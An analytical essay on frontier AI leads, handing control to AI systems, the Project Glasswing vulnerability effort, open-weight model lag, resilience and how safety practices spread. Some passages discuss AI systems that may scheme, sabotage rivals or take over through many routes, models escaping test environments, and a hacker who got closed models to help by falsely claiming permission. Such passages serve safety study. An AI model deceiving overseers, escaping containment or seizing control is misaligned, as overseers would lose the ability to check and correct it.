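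This strongly supports the critics, because it comes from people who are trying to use a short lead well and who assume a responsible company. But it is a judgement about a future situation, and it applies only to leads of a year or less. With a lead of several years, the company could pause earlier and wait for much better evidence. Greenblatt and Larsen also expect real companies to behave much less sensibly than their plan recommends.

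Companies might not notice when they have handed over control. AI Futures Project's draft *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) separates handing off trust from handing off decisions. A company hands off trust when its AI systems become able to take over if they choose to. It hands off decisions when those systems make the important decisions in practice, even if people still formally approve them. The draft predicts that people in charge of powerful AI will generally hand off trust too early and decisions too late. A company could truthfully say that humans still make its decisions while running AI systems that could overpower those humans.

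In the discussion of the draft, Greenblatt argued that it could be right to hand off trust to AI systems despite a serious chance that they are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. One of the draft's authors answered "Hold the line" and objected to treating such a handoff as normal or reasonable, while granting that the two mostly agreed. The objection matters in practice because if every company expects the others to hand off early, each has less time to make its own systems safe.

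### Who decides what happens next

Handing off to AI systems doesn't end the acute risk period, because the systems still have to prevent anyone else from building a misaligned superintelligence. Greenblatt and Larsen describe four ways the systems might succeed.

| End state | What it depends on | Does it stop rivals against their will? |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's AI systems solve alignment and share the solution | The solution has to be cheap enough for competitors to use | No |
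| They outrace every competitor | Safe development has to be fast enough to stay ahead | Not in itself, but the winner could then dictate terms |
| Regulation bars competitors or makes them use the solution | Governments have to act, and foreign rivals have to be covered too | Disputed at home; abroad, it depends on whether they agree |
| The leader's side sabotages its competitors | It has to be strong enough to hack them, corrupt their AI or take over the world | Yes |

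Only the first option clearly ends the danger without overriding anyone, and it works only if the alignment tax is low. If safety still takes much extra time and resources, competitors in a hurry won't adopt the solution, and the leader may lose ground by using it. The leader's AI systems would then have to stay ahead of everyone, wait for governments or turn to sabotage. Governments tend to be slow, and the plan assumes there isn't much time.

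By then the AI systems would be choosing among these options. Greenblatt and Larsen write that people inside the leading project will no longer need an overall strategy. This is awkward for a company that has promised never to use force. The company could order its AI systems to keep the promise, and Redwood Research wants the systems to stay under the ultimate control of some group of people. But Redwood also lists sabotaging foreign adversaries among the ways the systems might buy time.

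After people hand over strategy to AI systems, a promise not to use force is only as reliable as the alignment of the systems that have to keep it. Suppose the systems report that only sabotage can prevent a catastrophe next month. The people in charge could refuse, but they would have little chance of checking the claim, and they would have handed over the strategy because they couldn't keep up. *Types of Handoff to AIs* compares them to a child king who trusts his vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier.

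### Weaker systems and stepping aside

The pressure to deploy unverified systems is much weaker if peaceful protection doesn't require the leader's newest AI. One reader of Critch's essay argued that developers should always use the weakest and least general system that can do the job, because such a system is easier to align and test. The reader compared this to giving a phone app as few permissions as possible.

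Suppose the leader is L months ahead, its rival develops AI at the same pace, and a defence works only if it uses AI that is m months more advanced than the attacker's. The leader will have the necessary system L − m months before the rival becomes dangerous, and can spend that time testing it. With a nine-month lead and a defence that works with AI no better than the attacker's, the leader has nine months for testing. If the defence needs a six-month advantage, the leader has three months. If it needs a ten-month advantage, the system won't be ready in time.

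So the pressure to use an unverified system is greatest when a defence needs nearly the whole lead. Repairing software may need little or no lead, since a flaw that last year's model found and fixed stays fixed. Catching a hostile AI that can invent new kinds of attack might need a much larger lead, especially if attack is easier than defence, as Tyre feared. The reply helps least with the handoff in Plan C, because that needs AI that can take over research and strategy.

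Waiting also allows time for events that the simple comparison omits. The rival might run into technical trouble, or governments might intervene. Suppose there is a one in five chance that, during the first six months, governments agree to stop everyone from deploying until the risk falls to 5 percent. In the original example, the total risk of planning to wait six months would then fall from 29 to about 24 percent, while the risk of deploying at once would stay at 30 percent because a later agreement could not undo an early catastrophe.

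The leader can also let itself be overtaken, as Clymer suggested. Greenblatt and Larsen call this "self immolation" and suggest that the company give its safety research to whoever goes on to hand off to AI. In the original example, this would beat the best deployment plan only if the shared research cut the rival's risk from 50 percent to below 29 percent, which is a large reduction to expect from it.

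Competitors might also fail to use it properly. Greenblatt and Larsen think this is a real possibility, but warn that a leader who wants to stay in the race has an obvious motive to believe it. They find it quite plausible that people will, in hindsight, see stepping aside as the morally right choice, but they think companies are unlikely to do it because their chief executives will push hard to stay ahead.

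## Whether defences can be built before the lead runs out

If today's AI is good enough to build the defences, a leader has much less reason to rush out an unverified system. But the leader still has to get those defences in place before attackers have AI of similar strength. Anthropic provided a real example in April 2026, when it withheld from the public a model that was unusually good at hacking and gave it to organisations that could use it to repair software.

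### The adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the time available for this an adaptation buffer. It runs from a dangerous capability's first appearance at the frontier until the capability is widely available. During that time, people know roughly what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI, and can prepare. A defence is ready in time only if

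**adaptation buffer > time to find the weakness + time to build the defence + time to install it**

Each system that needs protection has to be secured before the lead runs out, and a country might manage this for its web browsers but not for its water pumps.

The buffer exists because the first developer to reach a capability pays far more for it than later ones do. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that more efficient training lets small developers afford capabilities they previously could not, but also lets large developers reach new ones. So large developers usually discover a new capability first, and others follow as the cost falls. If the cost falls threefold each year, as in the estimate that MIRI's researchers cite, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $4 million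 in five years. Running a model gets cheaper too. According to a 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics chips catch up with the frontier within a year.

Toner concludes that governments can't keep a fixed level of capability away from terrorists indefinitely. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She still favours delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities and using the extra time to make society more resilient. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), arguing that controlling who gets AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

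A lead can protect people without coercing anyone if the leader keeps its new model private for a while and lets defenders use it. Forecasting also helps, because people who see a capability coming can start building defences before anyone has it. But Toner thinks the world's chances are poor if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic didn't release the model, but gave access through Project Glasswing to organisations whose software much of the world depends on, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

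Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

Progress was slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Another 827 confirmed flaws were still unreported. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had so many reports that they asked Anthropic to send them more slowly. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers using a publicly available Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws.

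By early November, Anthropic had listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629, or about one in eight of those reported. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes and says that the result looks like a staggering failure.

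KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, explains the difference. The lower figure includes only flaws that Anthropic's public list marks as fixed, while the higher one also includes flaws that maintainers fixed without replying to the report. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repaired in their own products, so both understate what the Glasswing project achieved overall. They better indicate how hard it is to repair open-source software, although many reports were only weeks old in November and maintainers may yet act on them.

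Some of the reported flaws don't need fixing. Outside security firms checked only about a sixth of the findings and judged 94 percent of those valid. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. KIberblick also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

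Sorting the dangerous flaws from the rest takes longer than finding them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had reviewed about 6,000 candidate flaws in six months, or roughly 1,000 a month. Between late May and early November, the list of candidates grew by about 2,800 a month. At those rates the backlog keeps growing, so a longer buffer alone wouldn't clear it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced a gradual shift in support from finding flaws to repairing them and getting the repairs to users.

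An organisation that controls both the software and the people who repair it can do much better. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Those issues may have been less serious than the open-source flaws, but the contrast with 629 is large enough to suggest that how the repair work is organised matters at least as much as AI.

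### How long the defenders had

For Glasswing's partners, the buffer had begun by 7 April. It ended when anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability, and people disagree about when that happened.

In June, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute similarly reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

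Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers it as capable as Mythos by all measures. If that is right, defenders had four to five months.

By Epoch AI's cyber security index, defenders have somewhat longer. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, a little below Mythos's 165 and above the 157 of a closed model from March. Barry therefore put the lag at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. No open-weight model had matched Mythos on the index by then, so the buffer had already lasted more than six months. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, though, and a difference of five points may matter little to an attacker.

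The lag is shorter when measured across all abilities. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models available to the public. It was 64 days behind when its developer released it on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release shortens it. Defenders should plan around the lag on release day, because attackers get the model then. Defenders may have longer than 64 days if the leader holds its model back from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

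Suppose, then, that the buffer ended in August. Software developers usually get 90 days to repair a flaw before the person who found it publishes the details. To give a maintainer all 90 days before GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic had to report the flaw by sometime between early May and early June. That was enough time for Mozilla, which was repairing its own browser, but not for most of the open-source flaws, which Anthropic was still checking months later. Anthropic plans to cut the period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027. This may get maintainers to act sooner, but if they can't keep up, attackers will also learn the details sooner.

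Some attackers didn't have to wait for an open-weight model. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed American models. He got the models to help mostly by telling them he had permission. So the buffer also depends on whether the leader can stop customers from misusing its models. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, it said no company yet had strong enough safeguards.

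Another buffer has already begun. In December, AISI reported that two newer OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a set-up error gave them extra initial access, so a well-defended company might fare better. But if open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a model with similar abilities by the middle of 2027, or in March if the lag is three months.

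### After the buffer ended

Attackers began using open-weight models on a large scale almost at once. On 31 August, one person used several hundred AI agents to attack a type of server that schools and offices use to manage printing. The agents broke into 395 organisations in 48 countries, about half of them schools. The flaws had been public for four days, according to *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay for a venture capital firm.

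Few organisations can install a repair that quickly. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies haven't patched yet. Technical staff often have to check that a patch won't crash anything, and many patches require them to shut systems down for a while. In 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts, 59 days after Microsoft released a patch. Some equipment never gets a patch. This autumn, attackers targeted supermarket refrigeration controllers that no longer receive updates.

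Publishing a repair can also help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. Both browsers now get weekly updates, but the model needed less than two days. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relays a warning that even a rumour about a flaw can be enough for an AI agent to find it, which makes it harder for open-source developers to keep flaws secret while they write a patch.

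Ezra and Zhang cite figures from the security company Mandiant showing that the average time between the disclosure of a security flaw and the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. By 2025, attacks were starting a week before disclosure on average. Governments and professional criminals caused most of that change, but AI has made the problem worse by letting a single person with little skill attack just as quickly.

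The damage has been serious but well short of a catastrophe. Before the worst of it, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. After a rush of critical flaws that some people called "Black October", he was nervous about this claim but largely stood by it. He expects companies to go through an expensive and difficult period as they learn to handle software differently.

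But his evidence comes from the autumn, after Glasswing's partners had spent months repairing some of the world's most important software, so it doesn't show how much damage the same attacks would have done in April. A figure from VulnCheck is ambiguous for the same reason. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, but the others may have been of little use to them or may have been repaired in time.

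### Why repairs matter more than searching

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that whether a technology favours attack or defence can change as both sides invest more. For example, a small army can't guard a whole border, so an invader can go around it. If both armies grow, the invader benefits at first, but the advantage shifts to the defender once it has enough troops to cover the whole border.

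They expect something similar when attackers and defenders both search for software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side has the same chance of finding any one of them. The attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender hasn't repaired. The table shows the average number of flaws the attacker can use. The last column uses roughly the proportion of reported open-source flaws that maintainers had patched by November.

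| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | If they repair half | If they repair one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 | 87 |

Better AI helps attackers at first. It eventually helps defenders instead if they repair every flaw they find, but it keeps helping attackers if defenders repair only a small share.

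A lead makes little difference if defenders repair only a few of the flaws they find. Suppose some software has 100 flaws, and defenders with a better model find 99 of them while attackers find 90. If defenders repair all they find, attackers have about one usable flaw left, compared with nine if defenders had also found only 90. If defenders repair one in eight of the flaws they find, attackers have 79 left, compared with 80. A leader that wants to protect people may therefore do more good by paying engineers to repair software, or by building AI that can write and test patches, than by gaining another few months.

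The number of flaws that can be found isn't fixed, because programmers keep writing new code and better models find flaws that older ones missed. In November, six months after the big Firefox repair, a new OpenAI model found another 81 flaws in the browser, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The drop from 271 to 81 is only weak evidence that flaws are running out, because the two searches were too different.

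### Epidemics

Once someone has written a software patch, copying it takes almost no effort. Most defences against threats other than cyberattacks are physical and take time to build, even with AI.

| Threat | Main defences | Likely slowest step | Does partial protection help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software that still gets updates | Patches | Checking flaws and installing patches | Yes, on every system that has the patch |
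| Attacks on equipment that no longer gets updates | Replacing it or taking it off the internet | Buying and fitting new equipment | Yes, at every site that does this |
| Engineered epidemics | Masks, vaccines, early detection, checks on orders for DNA | Testing, manufacturing and delivery | Yes, and enough of it stops the epidemic |
| Misaligned AI | Secure computers, monitoring, AI that people can trust | Probably establishing that trust | Perhaps very little |

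COVID-19 shows how long the physical steps take. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days. But no vaccine with results from a large trial reached the public until December. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. A buffer of four to seven months for biological weapons, like the one for hacking, would be too short for a new vaccine even if AI designed it on the first day.

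The best defences are therefore those people can prepare without knowing which disease is coming. Toner, who says she isn't an expert in biosecurity, suggests stockpiling protective equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for outbreaks and developing medicines that work against many viruses at once. These measures don't require the newest AI, but they have to start early. A factory making a million reusable masks a month would take more than four years to equip 50 million essential workers. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for this threat had already begun, since AI companies were warning that their models might soon help beginners make known pathogens.

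Two things make building defences in time easier than it sounds. Attackers face physical delays too, because they need a laboratory, materials and practical skill as well as a model. Defenders also don't have to protect everyone, so a country that is only partly ready can still avoid the worst. If each infected person would normally infect three others, measures that prevent slightly more than two-thirds of those infections will make the epidemic shrink.

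A lead of months matters less here than in cyber security. The leader can help most by warning governments early and keeping its models from helping attackers. Most of the remaining work falls to governments and manufacturers, who could have begun it years ago.

### Resilience as a general policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would apply this approach to AI as a whole. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should base their AI policy on resilience. People disagree deeply about where AI is heading, and resilience is useful in many of the futures they expect. The main alternative, nonproliferation, would restrict powerful AI to a few trusted developers. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone relying on those few developers not to fail.

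The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though the need for enriched uranium makes enforcement easier. Published AI models have no comparable physical bottleneck.

This part of the argument looks stronger now that a Chinese developer has come close to matching Mythos within months. Uren had already advised governments in June to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model of that level.

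Recent AI capabilities have made some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other premises outdated. They doubted that AI would far outperform trained people at many real-world mental tasks. It now appears to do so at finding software flaws, since several of Glasswing's partners say they find them more than ten times as fast as before.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expected AI to transform society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That is still true of a hospital that takes months to install an update, but the person who attacked the printing servers didn't need anyone's approval. They treat slow adoption as a reason to expect time to adapt, but it becomes a source of danger if attackers adopt AI in days and defenders take months.

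The view that tools for finding flaws tend to help defenders has held up better, at least for companies that can repair their own code. It is less clearly true for open-source software.

The policy still makes sense after these changes, but keeping the original timetable would be a mistake. The likelihood that attackers will have powerful AI within months is a reason to build resilience faster.

### Misaligned AI

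Resilience is least developed against misaligned AI, the threat that matters most for the acute risk period. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. Toner takes the danger seriously but says her argument doesn't cover it, because people have no experience of machines more capable than themselves. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 also describes the resilience agenda for misaligned AI as less developed.

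A lead may not give defenders time to prepare for a misaligned system. Criminals usually get a hacking capability some time after the leader does, so the leader can use it for defence first. But a misaligned system is dangerous as soon as somebody builds it, and the leader may be the one who does. A lead gives defenders time only against the misaligned systems that other developers build later.

They could use that time to close some of the routes such a system might take. Securing computers would leave it less to steal, which is part of what Christiano means by consuming its "free energy". Checks on DNA orders would obstruct the plan in Yudkowsky's illustration. But Tyre's point that the attacker picks the method applies here too, so the system could try a route they haven't closed.

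Suppose a misaligned system has 20 independent ways to take over, and defenders have a 95 percent chance of blocking each. The chance that they block all 20 is only about 36 percent. Blocking 95 percent of the routes would be a great success against ordinary criminals, because the damage done through the rest would be limited and people could recover from it.

A takeover is much less likely to succeed if the system has to get through several stages. Lambert observes that finding a flaw is only one step in a real cyberattack. If a takeover requires five steps in a row, and defenders have an even chance of stopping each one, it succeeds about 3 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement about defence is over whether a takeover is more like needing just one of 20 routes to work or having to complete five steps in a row.

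Defenders have no safe way to find out whether their defences would stop a takeover, because the only complete test is a real attempt. They can measure parts of a defence, such as how many flaws have been patched or how fast a factory makes masks. They can also practise against weaker AI systems, but this helps only if stronger ones behave in similar ways.

Clymer expects the best defence to be another AI of about the same strength. If so, building that defence includes establishing that people can trust the AI with the job, and nobody has a good estimate of how long that will take.

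## Whether safety methods and norms spread from the leader to others

The world needs fewer defences against misaligned AI if fewer developers build it. A leader might reduce that number without threatening anyone, by working out how to build AI safely and getting its rivals to build it that way too. Rivals might copy a method because it is cheap, adopt a practice to avoid losing staff and customers, or have to obey a law based on what the leader already does.

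Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and he restated the argument in November 2026 at the start of his essay proposing AI legislation. A company takes part by showing that responsible practices are possible and letting market forces push others to follow. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that being ahead gives a company the most influence over others' practices but also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he adds that the approach still works for a company that isn't first, though less powerfully.

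### What safety costs a rival

Whether a rival copies a safety method depends largely on the alignment tax, which is the extra money, time or performance a developer gives up to build AI safely. If a method makes a model 2 percent worse at the work customers pay for, a rival may adopt it voluntarily, because avoiding one scandal could be worth more than the lost performance. If the method makes the model 40 percent worse, a rival that is racing won't use it, even if the leader explains it clearly.

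The tax can also take the form of slower development. A developer that slows down by 2 percent for a year ends up about a week behind where it would have been, while one that slows down by 40 percent ends up nearly five months behind. Five months is longer than the average gap Epoch AI measured this year between open-weight and closed models.

Reducing the tax doesn't always change what rivals do. If a rival will accept a tax of up to 5 percent, research that cuts it from 40 percent to 20 won't affect that rival's choice, but a cut from 6 percent to 4 will. A leader that hopes others will copy its methods should therefore keep reducing the tax, even after it is low enough for the leader's own use.

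The extra computing power that a safety method requires can fall sharply, as it did for Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The version Anthropic published in early 2025 cut the success rate of jailbreaks in its tests from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, but running the model took about 24 percent more computing power. A version from January 2026 took only about 1 percent more. But these filters are separate from the model, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. To get the same protection, the model's developer would have to stop publishing its parameters, which for some companies would mean abandoning their business model.

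A few safety methods also make AI models more useful. In 2017, Christiano, Amodei and several colleagues showed how to train AI on human judgements of its behaviour, partly as safety research. OpenAI found in 2022 that people preferred answers from a language model trained this way to answers from an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. Nearly every developer now uses some version of the technique, including the Chinese companies. It spread because it made better products, and those products drew more money and competitors into the field, a side effect Amodei concedes.

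The safety methods that matter most for ending the acute risk period may take a lot of time. Spending months checking whether a system is scheming uses up much of a short lead, and customers can't tell from the product whether a company has done the checking.

### Staff and customers

A rival may accept a higher tax if it would lose good people by refusing. Amodei says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

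This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and he doesn't name the practices. Becoming interested in a practice is also easier than adopting it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that some candidates name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. That would give rivals a false idea of how much the practice matters to recruits.

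Competition for staff is best at spreading safety practices that outsiders can see. A recruit can easily find out whether a company publishes safety reports, but not whether it cut its tests short before a launch. Customers probably do less to spread practices that prevent catastrophes. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data, because a leak would hurt the bank. But it has little reason to pay extra to prevent a disaster that would also hit everyone who bought the cheaper model.

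Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top on safety standards, and is drawing others into both. That might be a reasonable trade if the standard at the top were good enough, but Mowshowitz considers it woefully inadequate. If he is right, the world gets superintelligence sooner, with a standard that won't make it safe. He also points to Amodei's own admission that a company in second place can raise other companies' standards.

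That admission matters more when a company's influence depends less on its rank. Suppose a company could get its rivals to cut their risk by 30 percent if it were in first place and by 25 percent if it were in second. The extra five points would have to justify all the additional speed that comes from being first. Amodei could reply that if Anthropic stepped back, a less careful company would set the pace. But that is an argument about who should lead, and it doesn't depend on rivals following the leader's example.

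Copying an inadequate standard can still be better than having none. Suppose ten developers each use a different method, and each method independently has a 10 percent chance of failing on superhuman AI. The chance that at least one fails is 65 percent. If all ten copy the leader's method, the chance of any failure is only 10 percent. But if that method fails, all ten systems fail together, and nobody has the aligned AI that Christiano and Karnofsky were relying on to contain the others. Copying therefore reduces the danger if a single failure would be fatal, but may increase it if the world could survive a few.

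### How safety frameworks spread

The best-documented case of a practice spreading is the frontier safety framework, a document in which a company sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. Four more companies signed later, and by March 2025, 12 had published frameworks.

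When this began in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead of Anthropic's best model, so the history supports Mowshowitz's point about second place. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the first half of February 2025, just as the deadline they had agreed with governments arrived, which suggests that Anthropic's example wasn't the only influence.

Companies have kept some of their safety promises. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent two months later. But Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before it published the model's safety report, and xAI missed its own deadline for a final safety framework by about three months.

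Some frameworks also became weaker. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. This is the opposite of a Race to the Top, because one company's carelessness can allow another to do less. Companies have also loosened some of their promises to pause.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on superintelligence, has had expert panels grade AI companies on safety. The table shows the overall grades of the seven companies graded in both 2025 rounds.

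| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |

Four of the six companies ranked below Anthropic improved their grades in five months, while Anthropic's didn't change. The others seem to have been catching up with the most careful company, although changes in the grading may explain part of the improvement. But Anthropic's grade was only a C+, and in both rounds no company got better than a D for its plans to keep superhuman AI from causing a catastrophe.

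The graders worked largely from what companies had published or told them, so a company could raise its grade by writing better documents. A published framework is good evidence that a company has thought about certain dangers, and it gives staff and journalists commitments to hold the company to, but it is weak evidence of what the company will do when following the framework means delaying a product. Outsiders can learn that only from cases where a company did delay, or from people who worked there when it made the decision.

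### From example to law

A law can get a rival to adopt a safety method it would never choose voluntarily, because its competitors have to bear the same burden. If every company in a market has to slow down by 40 percent, none of them falls behind the others as a result.

The practices of careful companies can become the model for such laws. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, has required large AI developers since January 2026 to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Amodei now wants legislation to add outside testing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's.

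In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic Karpf (2026) argued in September that Amodei only ever asks for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. The suspicion is fair for tests that Anthropic already carries out, since a law requiring them would make it do almost nothing new. It fits the speed limits less well, because they would hold back the fastest company most, though limits on everyone would also make it harder for the others to overtake.

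A company's example can also influence a government directly. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos caused alarm in Washington, and by May the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the strongest new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Fifteen months earlier, President Trump had set out to free AI from government constraints. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government also signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

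A June executive order then called for a voluntary framework for how developers should deal with the government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government has kept the framework private and that smaller companies are unhappy about it. Few other developers are likely to adopt a standard that they can't read and that only the largest companies helped to shape.

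On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the two-page document sets out for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

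- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

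Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators about two weeks earlier, so something like its practice reached five other companies very quickly. The Accord's version is weaker, because a company can meet its third requirement with an ordinary outside audit, whereas Amodei had asked for evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic's example probably wasn't the only cause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models had gotten out of test environments, which gave the whole industry a reason to promise better controls.

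The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, likewise sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Another weakness is that nobody has settled who checks the auditors. Desai (2026) is right to point this out in *Schellman CEO*, although Desai's own company sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may carry them out.

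### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are meant to show whether a company does what it promises in its documents. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to staff. In October, Anthropic gave this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

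Anthropic can still keep evaluators' evidence out of public view. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but the assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

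Anthropic may well have a good reason to keep some details confidential, but protecting its lead this way can make its safety practices harder for others to follow. Some of the details that would let other people check its safety claims would also help a rival catch up. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the evaluators as the solution, since they can see the confidential material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. Those conclusions can reassure a government that trusts an evaluator such as METR, but they are much less useful to another developer that wants to learn how to manage the same risks.

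Karpf doubts that the evaluators will be independent. Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, but the government requires their presence and can impose large fines. Karpf expects that evaluators who earn a fraction of what their neighbours do will end up applying for jobs at Anthropic, and that those who earn as much will be paid by people deeply invested in the company. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

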